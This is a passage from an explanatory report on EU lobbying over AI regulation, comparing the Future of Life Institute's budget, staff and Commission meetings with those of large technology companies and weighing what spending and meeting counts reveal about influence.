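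Finally, the declarations may be wrong. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory believe many companies report too little. One of their examples is the airline KLM, which declares 3 FTE and a Brussels office on a budget of €100,000 to €199,999. FLI has a similar number of lobbyists and reports at least twice the cost. The two groups also cite the arms manufacturer Leonardo, which declares 7 FTE on a smaller budget than FLI's.

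Overstatements have been larger, however. After publishing the first edition of the study, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025), the groups complained about suspicious entries. The changes that followed were worth €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million were increases and the rest were reductions or deleted entries. For the 2026 edition, the groups removed 16 of the 189 entries above €1 million because they thought the sums were implausibly high.

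Some spending on influence may not appear in a company's declared budget. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* argues that technology companies fund research organisations because those organisations' analysis will mostly support their positions. FLI's grants to other groups also appear to fall outside the €446,619 it declared.

### Who gets meetings with the Commission

FLI's seven recorded Commission meetings span up to five years. American companies averaged 5.5 Commission meetings each between the start of 2025 and September 2026, compared with 2.4 for European companies, according to an analysis by the publication Emerce that Kitson reports. Apple, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the American companies with the most meetings.

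The best count of meetings on AI is still Corporate Europe Observatory's for 2023, in which companies and trade associations had 84 of the 97 meetings and civil society had 12. Google alone had ten meetings with Commissioners and their cabinets, more than FLI's recorded total on all subjects.

The pattern was similar in the Parliament, where FLI was active. By 12 October 2023, members had registered 277 meetings on AI that year, of which 185 were with industry and about one in ten with civil society. The researchers searched the meeting records for AI-related words, so they would have missed meetings with vague titles. They also collected the data just before the wider duty to publish meetings took effect.

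The technology industry as a whole had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament in the first half of 2025, according to *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025). That is slightly more than one Commission meeting per working day.

The Commission also invited companies to help prepare the digital omnibus. Of the 138 participants in five of its "reality checks", 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations, according to LobbyControl.

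Meeting counts leave out some kinds of access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that companies building AI models could attend dedicated workshops with the experts leading the drafting of the Code of Practice. About 350 other organisations took part in working groups and large plenary sessions, where they submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft.

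The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that all participants had the same opportunity to contribute through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Google made a different complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. This was true of the process as a whole but not of the workshops.

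### Do the campaign groups compare FLI with the companies?

The two groups do not appear to have made this comparison. *Byte by byte* does not name FLI, nor does the summary of *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, Corporate Europe Observatory's February 2023 report on lobbying over the AI Act. The text of the 2026 spending study does not mention FLI either, and the study's method excludes it by covering only companies and trade associations with budgets of at least €1 million. News reports of the October 2025 study, including those by Kroet, Stieffatre and The Brussels Times, give no figure for FLI.

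The Code of Practice investigation mentions FLI as a critic of the companies. It quotes Risto Uuk, FLI's head of EU policy and research, who argued that the Commission's efforts to be friendly to business were "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". It does not compare budgets or staff.

Readers therefore have to calculate their own ratios between FLI and the companies, using the campaign groups' studies for the companies' figures and FLI's Register entry for its own.

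### Is existential risk a distraction?

Corporate Europe Observatory and FLI both want stricter rules for large AI companies, but they have different priorities. In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory argued that attention to existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, had helped large technology companies get access to political leaders and let them make voluntary commitments about the distant future. It argued that this attention also distracted from harm AI was already causing, such as biased systems that had falsely accused people of benefit fraud.

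The argument was about the companies and did not mention FLI. But FLI's stated purpose is to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, and the Politico article that NEWS.am summarised reported that some people similarly feared its concern with unlikely threats could distract from more pressing problems. FLI also says on its *About us* page that it works closely with leading AI developers when it prepares its policy positions.

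In the central dispute of late 2023, though, FLI opposed the companies. France, Germany and Italy wanted to exempt foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, from binding rules. In its November newsletter, *Save the EU AI Act*, FLI blamed this on two years of intense lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from French and German AI firms. FLI urged lawmakers to keep the rules.

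Corporate Europe Observatory was making much the same complaint as the newsletter that month, and the newsletter was not a reply to it. *Byte by byte* even relied on research by The Future Society, one of FLI's grantees, to describe the risks of the most advanced models. If talk of existential risk helped companies by leading to voluntary promises, FLI's demand for binding rules worked against that benefit.

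Lawmakers could still neglect present harms, whatever FLI intended, and the Code of Practice offers some evidence of this. Its second draft would have required companies to address "systemic" risks, such as nuclear risks and a loss of human oversight, and covered other risks with weaker provisions. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved to the weaker group, and the third draft moved it there. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to company lobbying and does not suggest that FLI or other groups worried about existential risk asked for it.

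### Does spending measure influence?

A larger lobbying budget buys more capacity. *Byte by byte* reports that during the final negotiations on the AI Act, Meta sent member states a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Few civil society groups could have produced anything similar, since they often had only one or two people to follow the whole Code of Practice process.

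But FLI seems to have had some success with a small team. It had three people in Brussels in 2022. According to NEWS.am, most of the people Politico spoke to at the time thought FLI was effective, and Google and Microsoft had lost some of the arguments in which FLI opposed them. These are impressions from one news article, and they do not show that FLI's work decided any part of the law.

The effect of the companies' lobbying is just as hard to prove. In 2023 the Parliament dropped a proposal to treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default, after a burst of industry meetings that March. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the lobbying appeared to have worked. In the later dispute over foundation models, governments had their own reasons to oppose strict rules. France, for example, hoped that Mistral AI would become a European rival to ChatGPT.

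Meeting counts have the same weakness. The *Financial Times* counted meetings with the Parliament and the Commission since June 2024, and Andersen reports 302 for Google, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon. Two environmental organisations had more, with 431 for WWF and 410 for Transport & Environment. The newspaper calls its figures estimates because it found errors and gaps in the records, but the environmental groups' lead is large. Even so, the groups struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy. Transport & Environment says it has become harder to meet members of the centre-right EPP, the largest group in the Parliament, while American companies have met politicians from across the political spectrum.
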